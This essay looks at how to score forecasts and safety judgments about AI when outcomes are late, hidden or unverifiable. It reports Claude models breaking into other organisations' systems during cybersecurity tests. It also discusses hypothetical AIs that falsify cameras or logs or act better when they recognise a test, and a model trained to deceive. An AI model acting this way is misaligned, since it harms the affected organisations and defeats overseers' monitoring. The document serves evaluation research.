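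The break-in settled much less about the broader judgments. Astra was not involved, so the incident couldn't show whether Astra was safe. Nor could it refute a claim that the risk of catastrophe was low, because a break-in is not a catastrophe. It did give people a reason to change their estimates, and Anthropic changed its own after a series of such disclosures, but nobody scored the earlier estimate as wrong. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of the company's Fable 5 model as "very low". By September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

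An incident can also stay hidden for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. In August it came across a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Someone resolving the question of whether Claude had broken into a real system in January would have wrongly recorded No at the end of July.

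People can disagree about what an incident means even when everyone knows about it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress. The letter described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this wording. The wording had some basis, because in all four cases a setup error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

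When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. A forecast of that percentage would be easy to score, but scoring a forecast that the model was "misaligned" would depend on whether the resolver counted overstepping the limits of a hacking exercise as misalignment.

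### When a system can influence the measurement

A wrong resolution usually comes from a careless resolver or a missing report, but a capable AI system might cause one when it is the system being judged. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, described this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system could protect the diamond, or it could let a thief take it and make the camera show a picture of the diamond. In either case, a resolver who relied on the camera would record that the diamond was safe.

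Asking the system about the diamond doesn't necessarily help. Its developers can train it to answer by rewarding the answers they believe are correct. But as long as the camera is accurate, a system that reports the truth earns the same reward as one that reports whatever people would conclude from the camera. The two give different answers only when the camera is misleading, and then the developers can't tell which answer to reward.

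Suppose an AI system runs a company's computer security and also keeps the logs used to score forecasts. The true chance of a break-in is 10% a month, but the system hides 80% of break-ins, so the logs show one in only 2% of months. A forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of about 0.020, while one who gives the correct 10% has 0.026 (lower is better). Asking more questions would only make an evaluator surer of the wrong ranking. Rechecking a random sample by hand wouldn't help unless the checker had evidence that the system couldn't alter.

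Developers already use AI systems to help with measurement. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The Risk Report also includes a section of Claude's comments on the assessment. Claude's involvement did not necessarily distort the results, but a misaligned reviewer would have an opportunity to do so.

A model could also mislead its evaluators without altering any records if it recognises a test and behaves better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely test an advanced AI by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to study proxies such as honesty instead.

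Proxies can fail even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's explanation that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without help. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier "very low" verdict for relying partly on evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. The post argues that the verdict was stated more confidently than the methods justified, but it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

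### What a question loses as it becomes checkable

An evaluator could try to turn one of these judgments into a proper forecasting question. The table starts with a question a minister or customer might ask, then gives increasingly precise versions of it.

| Version | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|
| Is Claude Opus 5.5 safe? | – |
| Is its risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low? | Misuse by people, and any smaller harm |
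| Will its misalignment cause a catastrophe before 2028? | Later effects, such as flaws it passes on to models it helps to train |
| Will it disobey its instructions and thereby cause ten deaths or $100 million of damage before 2028? | Near misses, and bad goals that it gets no chance to act on |
| Will Anthropic or AISI report before 2028 that it entered another organisation's computers without permission? | Dangers other than hacking, and break-ins that nobody detects or discloses |

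The last version would probably pass the usual filters, since it has a deadline and two named sources. But a forecaster might give it a 30% chance and the version about deaths and damage 0.1%. Her score on the last version would depend on what she knew about hacking tests and Anthropic's disclosure habits. The answer could even be misleading, because a No would be more likely if the company searched its records less thoroughly.

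The version about deaths and damage is closer to what the minister wants to know, but an evaluator can learn almost nothing about forecasters from it. It will very probably resolve No, and then a forecast of 1% scores only 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 0.1%. Other judgments about rare disasters have the same problem. Events common enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones tend to be poor substitutes for the disaster itself.

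A numerical threshold doesn't always prevent disputes either. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic states that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development. To decide how much acceleration is attributable to AI, a resolver has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a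 confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". With an interval that wide, a cautious resolver could reasonably have called the question of whether it had done so Ambiguous. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

### Three ways to decide whether AGI has arrived

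Forecasters face the same difficulty with artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Metaculus' question on "weakly general AI" uses fixed tests. A single system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges talk with it and try to tell it from a human. It must also solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of an American school exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

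These tests leave little to the resolver's judgment, but they reflect what seemed difficult when the author chose them. A system could prove new theorems and still not qualify because nobody had tested it on the game. The criteria also mention the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place, so the resolver will have to decide what counts as equivalent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question on AGI leaves the answer to a majority of panelists, which involves the same tradeoff as Metaculus' resolution councils. A forecaster might be 80% sure that AGI will exist by some date, and think the panel would recognise it 70% of the time if it existed and declare it by mistake 5% of the time if it didn't. Her best forecast that the panel will declare AGI is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 57%. If the panelists raise their standards as AI improves, they could declare AGI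 years later even though the technology has developed as she expected.

Another option is to let each forecaster define the term. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that grades public forecasts, includes an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program for checking proofs, as competently as he could. That definition made the prediction easy to grade as false, although most people mean more by AGI. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year. The post calls this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it harder to evaluate.

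### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the development of AI through 2027 in unusual detail, which gives readers more to check. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is unlikely.

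In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. Across the numerical predictions, it estimated that progress was about 0.65 times as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%.

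Even these grades involved judgment. The mean for the individual predictions was 0.75 and the median was 0.84. The authors preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about the pace of progress. For the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, they gave a grade of 1.04 against one trajectory from their model, but 0.66 against the line on their published graph, which contained an error. Someone who held them to what readers saw in 2025 would use the lower figure.

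A prediction's starting point can also be revised afterwards. The authors had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, and AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader that they lowered the estimate because of a later METR study. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the authors, attributes the low grade for this speed-up mostly to that revision rather than to slow growth.

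A made-up example shows how much the choice of starting figure can matter. Suppose the authors believed that AI made research 1.10 times as fast and predicted 1.30 by the end of the year. They later learn that the starting figure was really 1.00, and the year ends at 1.12. The speed-up grew by 10% of the predicted amount if measured from the original starting figure, and by 60% of it if measured from the corrected one.

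Such grades can also go out of date quickly. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and early in the year its authors judged that reality was behind the scenario. In November, Zvi read METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic as several months ahead of it. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. On METR's central estimate, AI's contribution could be anywhere from just above 1.5 times to 2 times.

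The authors quoted each of the scenario's descriptive passages and added a comment, such as "This seems correct" or "broadly accurate", but gave no score. They judged most of these predictions to be on pace. Where the scenario had programming agents taking instructions through the workplace chat services Slack and Teams, they found "the spirit of the prediction" correct but doubted that people used those services especially often. They also admitted clear misses, such as imagining the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals when the actual lead seemed closer to 0 to 2 months. One reader objected that the authors hadn't named the company in the lead, and thought the scenario's claim that companies would update their models "frequently" deserved a B at best because the authors had never specified how often.

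The passages on alignment were the hardest to grade. The scenario predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when, for example, Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors considered this a possible but unclear counterexample, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour. Metaculus would probably annul such a question, since the criteria didn't cover a mixture of prompted and unprompted behaviour.

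Another question in the scenario is whether a trained model is robustly committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things its evaluators can check. According to the scenario, researchers would have to read the model's internal workings to settle this, and they can't yet do that well enough. The authors' grading doesn't mention the question, though it may be the most important one in the 2025 part of the story for someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming safer.

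### Whether the parts add up

Optimists think evaluators can make progress by splitting a judgment into parts they can test. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of safely handing alignment research to AI systems, though he sees many ways to fail. He is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by trying it out or by formal proof. AI systems that did such research well could then help people automate the conceptual work, which is harder to judge.

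Researchers have begun to automate some of the alignment work that can be tested. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers had AI agents try to correct ten alignment failures through further training. They chose these failures partly because they could measure success with existing tests, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for compliance with harmful requests. They distinguish these failures from alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

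Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such successes will add up to a reliable verdict. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they describe the goal of automated alignment research as an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment without intending to deceive anyone. Humans would miss some errors because they are bad at judging the work, and they might also combine correct results in the wrong way.

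Anthropic's Risk Report shows where combining judgments can go wrong. It divides the case for low misalignment risk into eight claims, some with several parts. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The report bases this claim on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It concludes from each line separately that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

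Whether four such findings justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each one alone would lower the probability of hidden misalignment from 50% to 20%, which cuts the odds to a quarter. If the four are independent, together they give odds of 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, the probability stays at 20%. A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken several findings at once. Scoring predictions based on each finding separately wouldn't reveal the overlap, because every set of predictions could look well calibrated.

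The report also needs a claim that its list of threats is sufficient. An evaluator can test each threat on the list, but those tests can't show that no threat is missing.

An outside reviewer can question such an argument without waiting for an outcome. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with that level of access can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't discover evidence the company left out.

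Controlled experiments partly answer the sceptics. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and then test whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can score their colleagues' answers against it. The experiment also tests several methods together, so it can expose weaknesses they share. Sceptics can still dispute whether planted flaws resemble those that would arise by accident, and whether results from present models hold for much stronger ones.

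Supporters of *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* would use experiments mainly to look for early hints of failure. They worry that handing research to AI may seem to go well at first and make people complacent. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that work to make AI more capable eventually faces an objective test, such as revenue, and that developers can recover from a failure and try again. The commenter argues that in alignment the final test is fallible human opinion, and there may be no second attempt.

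People can also agree on every individual forecast and still disagree about the larger question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because she thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close it is. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Two forecasters could also give the same probabilities for the results of every safety test next year and receive identical scores, though one might take good results as evidence that the model is safe and the other as evidence that it has learned to pass tests.

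## Scoring judgments when no outcome will arrive

Before giving up on outcomes, an evaluator should check whether she could pay to find some of the answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that proper scoring rules still reward honesty when a forecast has only a chance of being checked. Suppose a sponsor wants to know which of ten studies would replicate but can afford to repeat only one. She can collect forecasts on all ten, then choose one study at random to repeat and score the forecasts for that study. Each forecaster does best by being honest, whatever the others do.

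That approach fails for counterfactuals, for outcomes in 2100 and for verdicts such as "this research direction is sound", because no amount of money will buy the answer today. The evaluator then has to compare the forecast with something else, such as other people's forecasts, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, a panel's opinion, or related events that do resolve.

### Rewarding agreement

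The simplest substitute for an outcome is to reward two people for giving the same answer. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their words matched. The game paired players at random and banned some words, which made it hard for them to collude.

Lehmann explains the weakness with a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises it as an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Because the game rewards players for giving answers that everyone knows, it loses the knowledge that only an expert has.

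A better reference weakens this effect. "Proxy scoring" compares each forecast with a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the mean, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual. A forecaster who expects the mean to be closer to the truth than her own guess has a reason to report what she believes. Lehmann describes an experiment on low-probability events in which, compared with no reward for accuracy, proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In another experiment, people who earned more for being close to the median predicted the takings of Australian films better than chance, but much less accurately than when the same people were scored on real outcomes. The two sets of questions differed, so the scoring may not explain the gap in accuracy.

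### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for what they called unanswerable questions. Organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. One person can hardly move a group's median, so collusion is harder than it would be between two players.

In their first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some had no incentive to be accurate, some were scored on outcomes, and others were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The last group was significantly more accurate than the group without incentives. A second study used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, a question about causes that no single outcome can settle.

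Lehmann notes that the first experiment didn't test the mechanism in its basic form, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate elite team rather than each other's. They may have assumed that superforecasters are nearly always right, in which case predicting the team's forecasts would have felt the same as predicting the event. Two groups of ordinary people with little respect for each other's judgment might behave differently.

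When forecasters are scored on how well they predict a reference group's answers, someone who knows more than the group scores better by copying it than by reporting her own belief. ForecastBench's old rule of scoring open questions against the crowd had the same effect. An evaluator can ask for the forecaster's own belief as a separate number, but she is rewarded only for predicting the group.

The greater danger is an error that everyone shares. For example, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If an evaluator had used that figure to score a forecaster who said 30%, her penalty would have been about 0.08, while someone who copied the superforecasters would have had none. Once AI reached that level, her Brier score would have been 0.49 and the copier's 0.95. On a question about 2100, the evaluator would not live to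 see the outcome and correct the scores.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring each forecaster against a reference forecast made with more information than she had. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds whatever she knows privately, and reports a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance whether she will be last. The final forecast is used to score everyone except the last few participants, who get a flat fee.

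If the final forecast is r and a participant reports q, her score is the negative cross-entropy

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

This is the logarithmic score averaged over the final forecaster's probabilities, and higher is better. The market subtracts the score of the previous report, so it pays each participant for improving the forecast. A participant who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.26 if it is 30%.

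However, a participant can influence the forecast that will decide her score. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two reports. The market starts at 50%. The first participant has a private clue, which raises her estimate to 99% if it is good and lowers it to 49% if it is bad. It is bad. The second participant has almost no information of his own, so he will adopt roughly whatever she reports.

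If she honestly reports 49%, he also ends up near 49%, and her score before the subtraction is about −0.69. If she claims 99%, he believes her and ends up near 99%, and her score is about −0.06. Lying raises her score because agreement near certainty scores higher than agreement near 50%. Subtracting the previous score doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since she then gets about 0 for honesty and about 0.64 for lying.

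Now suppose the second participant knew the true answer. The first participant's honest report would still have an expected score of −0.69. Her lie would have an expected score of 0.49 × ln 0.99 + 0.51 × ln 0.01, or −2.35, because it gives No a 1% chance when she believes the chance is 51%. The market therefore needs enough new information to arrive between each participant's report and the final forecast to outweigh any lie.

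The proof that honesty pays requires several conditions:

- Participants are rational, care only about their average reward, and know this about each other.
- They share the same starting beliefs about the outcome and about what each clue would mean.
- Different clues lead to different probabilities, so that others can infer from a report what its author saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's clue gives no information about another's.
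- No clue is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

Under these conditions, if enough people report after a participant, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning anyone who misreports while the others are honest expects to do worse than by reporting honestly.

The number of people needed depends mainly on how informative the clues are. If each clue points to the right answer 70% of the time, then by the paper's formula 45 later reports guarantee that a participant can't expect the final forecast to differ from her own belief by more than one percentage point, whatever she reports. If clues are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149 later reports. These are worst-case figures, but the market clearly needs many participants. An organiser who wanted to score about 100 people and pay 45 others the flat fee would close the market with probability 1/145 after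 each report. Each participant would then have a 73% chance of getting a real score.

Srinivasan and colleagues left empirical tests for later. The independence condition is probably the hardest to meet in practice, because forecasters share so many sources that a fiftieth report may add little to the first.

### What anchors the price

Critics object that a self-resolving market has no fundamental value. An informed trader in an ordinary market can ignore the crowd because the event will eventually prove her right. No event settles a self-resolving market, so if she expects the other traders to stay wrong, she should trade as they do. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) compares this to the beauty contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people try to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

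They answer that traders who need to coordinate will look for something they all have in common, and that the only obvious candidate is the question itself, so everyone will take it at face value. They add that stock markets also settle bets at prices and still respond to how companies are doing. But shares pay dividends and companies get bought, so a shareholder can profit from being right even if other traders never agree with her, which weakens the comparison.

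Srinivasan and colleagues score earlier forecasts against the final one, which stands in for the truth because the final forecaster is better informed. This works for questions on which knowledge accumulates, such as whether a virus escaped from a laboratory, but less well if later participants will know nothing new. A market on human extinction could pay people before the catastrophe, but if the decisive evidence appears only when it is too late, the final forecast will be no better informed than the first.

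The market also has equilibria other than the honest one. Everyone could repeat the same number regardless of what they know, and no single person would gain by deviating. But because the market pays for improvement, nearly all of them would earn zero, which gives them a reason to prefer honesty. If a market instead scored each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later, participants could alternate between 0% and 100% and collect unlimited rewards. This is one reason the researchers prefer a single final reference.

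Manipulators are a more practical worry. If 20 of 200 participants want to push a forecast up and people arrive in random order, one of the 20 will make the final report 10% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports, which would reduce the effect of any single report. Letting trusted people report last would also help.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested a simpler version, which settled at the closing price. Six participants traded in groups of three on the share of black balls in a virtual urn. In each of ten rounds, one group's market settled on the true share and the other's on its own closing price. Both groups saw the same five random draws, and the markets closed at an unpredictable time. The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the markets that settled on the true share.

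That difference comes almost entirely from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions, and only four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid. In another experiment, which Ahlstrom-Vij reports in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, the two kinds were also about equally accurate on average.

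Urns are an easy case, though, because everyone knows what the question means, nobody cares about the answer, and the draws keep providing evidence about the right answer. Questions about AI alignment often have none of these features.

### Bayesian truth serum

Another family of methods rewards people for informative answers, even if others disagree with them. The psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced the best-known one, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

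Suppose an evaluator asks engineers whether they have ever skipped a required safety test. In total 30% say yes, but the average prediction was 20%. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) Everyone who said yes gets ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Someone who predicted 20% and 80% gets

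0.3 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.03,

and a perfect prediction gets 0.

Honest answers score best because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. An engineer who has skipped tests usually thinks the habit is more common than her colleagues do. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so it is the answer she expects to score highest. The argument holds only if the group is large, its members share starting beliefs, and people with the same answer draw the same conclusions about everyone else.

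Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Respondents who were told that truthful answers would earn more for charity admitted to more of these practices. This is evidence that the incentive made people more candid, but not that the method makes forecasts more accurate.

The mechanism is designed to find out what people think, so a sincere mistake can score higher than a correct answer. Suppose 95% of experts believe something false, and the group predicted that 90% would. The majority get ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.05, and the 5% who are right get ln(0.05/0.10), or −0.69.

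Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable questions and finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak". He blames the mechanisms' complexity, since an incentive can't work on people who don't understand it. Organisers can tell respondents that honesty is in their interest, but that tests respondents' trust in the organisers as much as it tests the mechanism.

### Peer prediction with language models

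Language models might be better suited than people to complicated incentives, because training can adjust a model to a reward whether or not the model understands the formula. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict another participant's answer.

Their procedure gives the same question to several models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, reads a second participant's answer, and estimates again. The second participant's score is

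ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

If the expert's estimate rises from 50% to 80%, the participant who helped earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If her answer is uninformative and the estimate stays at 50%, she earns nothing. If it misleads the expert into lowering the estimate to 30%, she loses 0.51. The procedure repeats this scoring for every pair of participants and every expert, then compares the averages.

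Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and to questions from 85 fields. In one experiment, they took a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive, and trained it to prefer the answer with the highest peer prediction score to the one with the lowest on each question. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

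In the same situation, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than 100 times. One plausible reason is that a judge has to decide whether a persuasive answer is true, whereas the expert only has to detect whether it makes other answers easier to predict.

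This is the most promising result for alignment among the agreement methods, because developers may soon have to evaluate systems that know more than any available judge. But the researchers could confirm that truthfulness had improved only because the questions had known answers, so such a test can't show whether the method works on questions whose answers are unknown.

Shared error is still a problem. If nine of ten models learned the same mistake from the same websites, an answer that repeats it will usually predict the other eight models' answers well. Qiu and colleagues would reply that a better-informed participant can often foresee where others will go wrong, so her answer may help the expert too. Her answer is more likely to help if she explains her reasoning than if she only gives a probability.

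Their main theorem also assumes that all the models share the same starting beliefs. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires large and varied groups. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, and two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most the same factor. The formula then requires about 1,474 participants and as many experts to be 95% sure that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants, all copies of one model. The method can work without the theorem's guarantee, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

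### Consistency checks

An evaluator can avoid relying on other forecasters by checking whether a forecaster's own probabilities are consistent with each other. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040. A forecaster who breaks one of these rules has made a mistake somewhere, and the evaluator can detect it without knowing any outcomes.

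Suppose a model gives 60% to "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100" and, asked separately, 50% to "AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2100". If it bought a contract on each claim at those prices, it would pay $1.10 for a pair that always pays out $1. Its two Brier penalties add up to 0.41 if the catastrophe happens and 0.61 if it doesn't. Lowering both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, would reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The reduction is 0.005 either way, so we don't need the outcome to know that the correction improves the score.

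The multiplication rule is useful for conditional questions because it applies even if the condition never occurs. A model that gives A a 40% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, should give a 20% chance to both happening. If it gives 30% instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but we can't tell which from this check alone.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether a model's judgments contradict each other. In these tests, GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which a record can't do. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions.

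*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. The researchers automatically generated related questions and measured each contradiction in the forecasts by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. They compared these measurements with Brier scores on resolved questions and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They also released a set of questions that will resolve in 2028, so that others can repeat the comparison over a longer period.

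This correlation may partly reflect general ability. A larger model is likely to be better at both arithmetic and forecasting, so consistency could separate strong models from weak ones without helping anyone choose between two strong ones. The correlation could also disappear if developers aim for consistency. A program can ask a model for both probabilities and adjust them until they sum to 100%, which removes the contradiction but adds hardly any knowledge.

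Consistency checks can show that a forecaster is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that she is right. Someone who gives 10% to events that happen 90% of the time, and 90% to their not happening, passes the first check every time. Her average Brier score would be 0.73, far worse than if she always said 50%. Likewise, a model might produce hundreds of consistent forecasts, all derived from the false assumption that a flawed training method is safe.

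### Panels that judge afterwards

A panel of people can judge a forecast even if no rule could have settled it. Unlike a resolution council, which declares an answer to a question, a panel can also grade an essay, a risk assessment or a choice of strategy. A panel could have graded the descriptive passages of *AI 2027*, which its authors graded themselves.

The evaluator stores the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then waits for more evidence. She gives the evidence to several experts without telling them who predicted what. Each expert answers alone before any discussion, because otherwise the most confident one may sway the rest. The evaluator scores the forecasts against the average answer and reports how much the experts disagreed.

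Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five experts is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if they all trained in the same school of thought and make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from high agreement among the experts, and so should choose people who disagreed about the subject beforehand.

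Knowing what happened also distorts judgment, because events tend to look more predictable after they happen. If a quiet year had followed OpenAI's training pause, a panel might have called the pause unnecessary for that reason alone. One precaution is to show half the experts only what was known at the time of the decision. Their grades measure the quality of the reasoning, and comparing them with the other half's grades shows how much knowing about later events changed the assessment.

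AI systems can also form a panel. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks a shuffled set of unnamed answers to the same question, including its own. Removing the names makes favouritism harder, although a model might recognise its own style. As in peer prediction, the models evaluate each other, but the rankings record each model's assessment of the answers, and the procedure does not reward honest ranking. If all the models missed the same error, they would agree on a bad answer.

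### Clusters of near-term indicators

The last substitute is to use the outcomes of related questions that resolve soon. To evaluate a claim such as "this training method will still work on much stronger systems", an evaluator could ask whether the method will work on the developer's next model, whether an outside team will reproduce the result by June, and whether testers will find a flaw that researchers have planted. Together, these questions cover more of the claim than any one of them does. This is similar to using a consumer test in place of a product's sales in proxy forecasting.

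An evaluator can use conditional trees to choose the indicators, keeping the events with the largest expected effect on the distant question. In the earlier example of an AI catastrophe, the warning sign's expected effect was sixteen times that of the other event.

The same values can serve as weights. Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.10 on the warning sign and 0.30 on the other event, while B has 0.15 and 0.10. B has the better plain average, 0.125 against 0.20. If the warning sign counts sixteen times as much, A has the better average, 0.11 against 0.15. A real comparison would need many such questions, but the example shows that the ranking can depend on the weights, which are themselves unscored opinions. The evaluator and forecasters from both sides of a dispute should agree on the weights before any results arrive.

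To validate a cluster, she can try it on older judgments that have since been settled. For instance, she could take past claims that a safety method would carry over to larger models, and check whether the indicators available at the time pointed to the right answer. However, an indicator can match past outcomes by chance. One that is unrelated to the outcome, and as likely to be right as wrong on each case, has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight of ten past cases. If she tries 40 such indicators, she should expect about two to do this well. She therefore needs to select indicators on one set of cases and test them on another.

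Past cases can't remove all doubt about an indicator. One that worked for weaker AI systems could fail for a system that recognises tests, and developers may improve the indicator without improving what it stands for. The method also can't help with a counterfactual about a single event, because indicators resolve only in the actual world.

The table compares the methods by what their scores measure and which unscored questions they can cover.

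| Method | What it measures | Exits it can cover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Agreement with a skilled group | Late or missing outcomes, unmet conditions, counterfactuals | Errors the group shares, and private knowledge |
| Self-resolving market | Agreement with a later, better-informed forecaster | Late or missing outcomes, unmet conditions, counterfactuals | Errors that no later participant corrects |
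| Bayesian truth serum | Agreement beyond what the group expected | Matters of opinion or private experience, including imprecise ones | Sincere mistakes |
| Peer prediction | How well one answer predicts others | Answers too hard for a judge to check, late or missing outcomes | Mistakes learned from the same sources |
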